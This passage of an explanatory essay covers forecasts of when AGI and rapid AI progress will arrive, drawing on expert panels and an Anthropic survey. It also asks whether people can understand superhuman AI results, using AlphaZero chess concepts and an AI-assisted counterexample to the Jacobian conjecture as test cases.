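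In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil is more exact, predicting that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. It is too early to test either prediction. AI's recent record makes the 2029 date look much less far-fetched than it did in 2005, but most of the experts surveyed this year still doubt it.

### How far apart forecasters are now

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was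 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

A date near 2050 is compatible with fast progress before then, because the definition requires one system to master every such occupation, including the one hardest for AI, and a majority of the panel to agree that it has. An AI could be far better than people at AI research years before it met this standard. The medians also predate the solution to Navier–Stokes and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3.

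People inside the AI companies expect more progress, and sooner. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and American adults many of the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded, against 39% of the public, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by then.

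The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and drew a similar connection between automation of their own work and unemployment, so they disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports the results of running the answers of the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults through Anthropic's economic model. The median staff member's answers imply that the American economy will grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's imply 5.4%. The staff figure is close to the 19% annual growth that would double output in four years, which Christiano treats as a sign of a gradual takeoff.

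Staff see unreleased models, which should help their forecasts. They also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect rapid progress, and many would profit from it. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 was above 60%. Outsiders had been far more doubtful about a related question in METR's August 2025 pilot, whether AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. Superforecasters put the chance at 8%. That now looks low, because METR later found that Anthropic's pace has almost doubled, though this finding doesn't settle the question.

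Wide disagreement doesn't by itself show that the future has become less predictable, because some forecasters may be wrong. It would be stronger evidence if the same people moved further apart when asked the same question again. LEAP repeated a question after nine months, asking forecasters to rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, so at least on this question, new evidence brought them closer together.

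### Understanding what nobody foresaw

People can understand a result afterwards even if they failed to predict it, so Vinge's milder claim, that progress will become less understandable, needs a separate test, which chess provides.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that rarely appear in human play. They kept only concepts that another neural network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time.

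So people can learn at least some ideas from a system that plays far better than they do. The experiment can't show how many, because Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that were hard to teach. It also had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

The Jacobian conjecture, a case from mathematics, concerns functions built from polynomials that take several numbers to several numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial function can always undo the first. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension.

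A counterexample of this kind is easy to check. To do so, you confirm that the determinant is constant, then find two different points that the function sends to the same place, which shows that the function has no inverse. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the example extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Mathematicians could confirm the answer almost at once and then work on understanding where it came from.

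That order of events fits Roden's version of the horizon better than Vinge's. Nobody could have written the counterexample in advance without solving the problem, but once it existed, people could follow it without a superhuman mind. Mathematics is a favourable case because an answer that is very hard to find can be very easy to check. A superhuman business plan or a new drug might take years to evaluate.

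Learning also takes time. The grandmasters studied a program that DeepMind had finished training in 2017, and it did not change while they learned from it. Mathematicians have less time to learn from each of today's models, because a new one comes out every few months.
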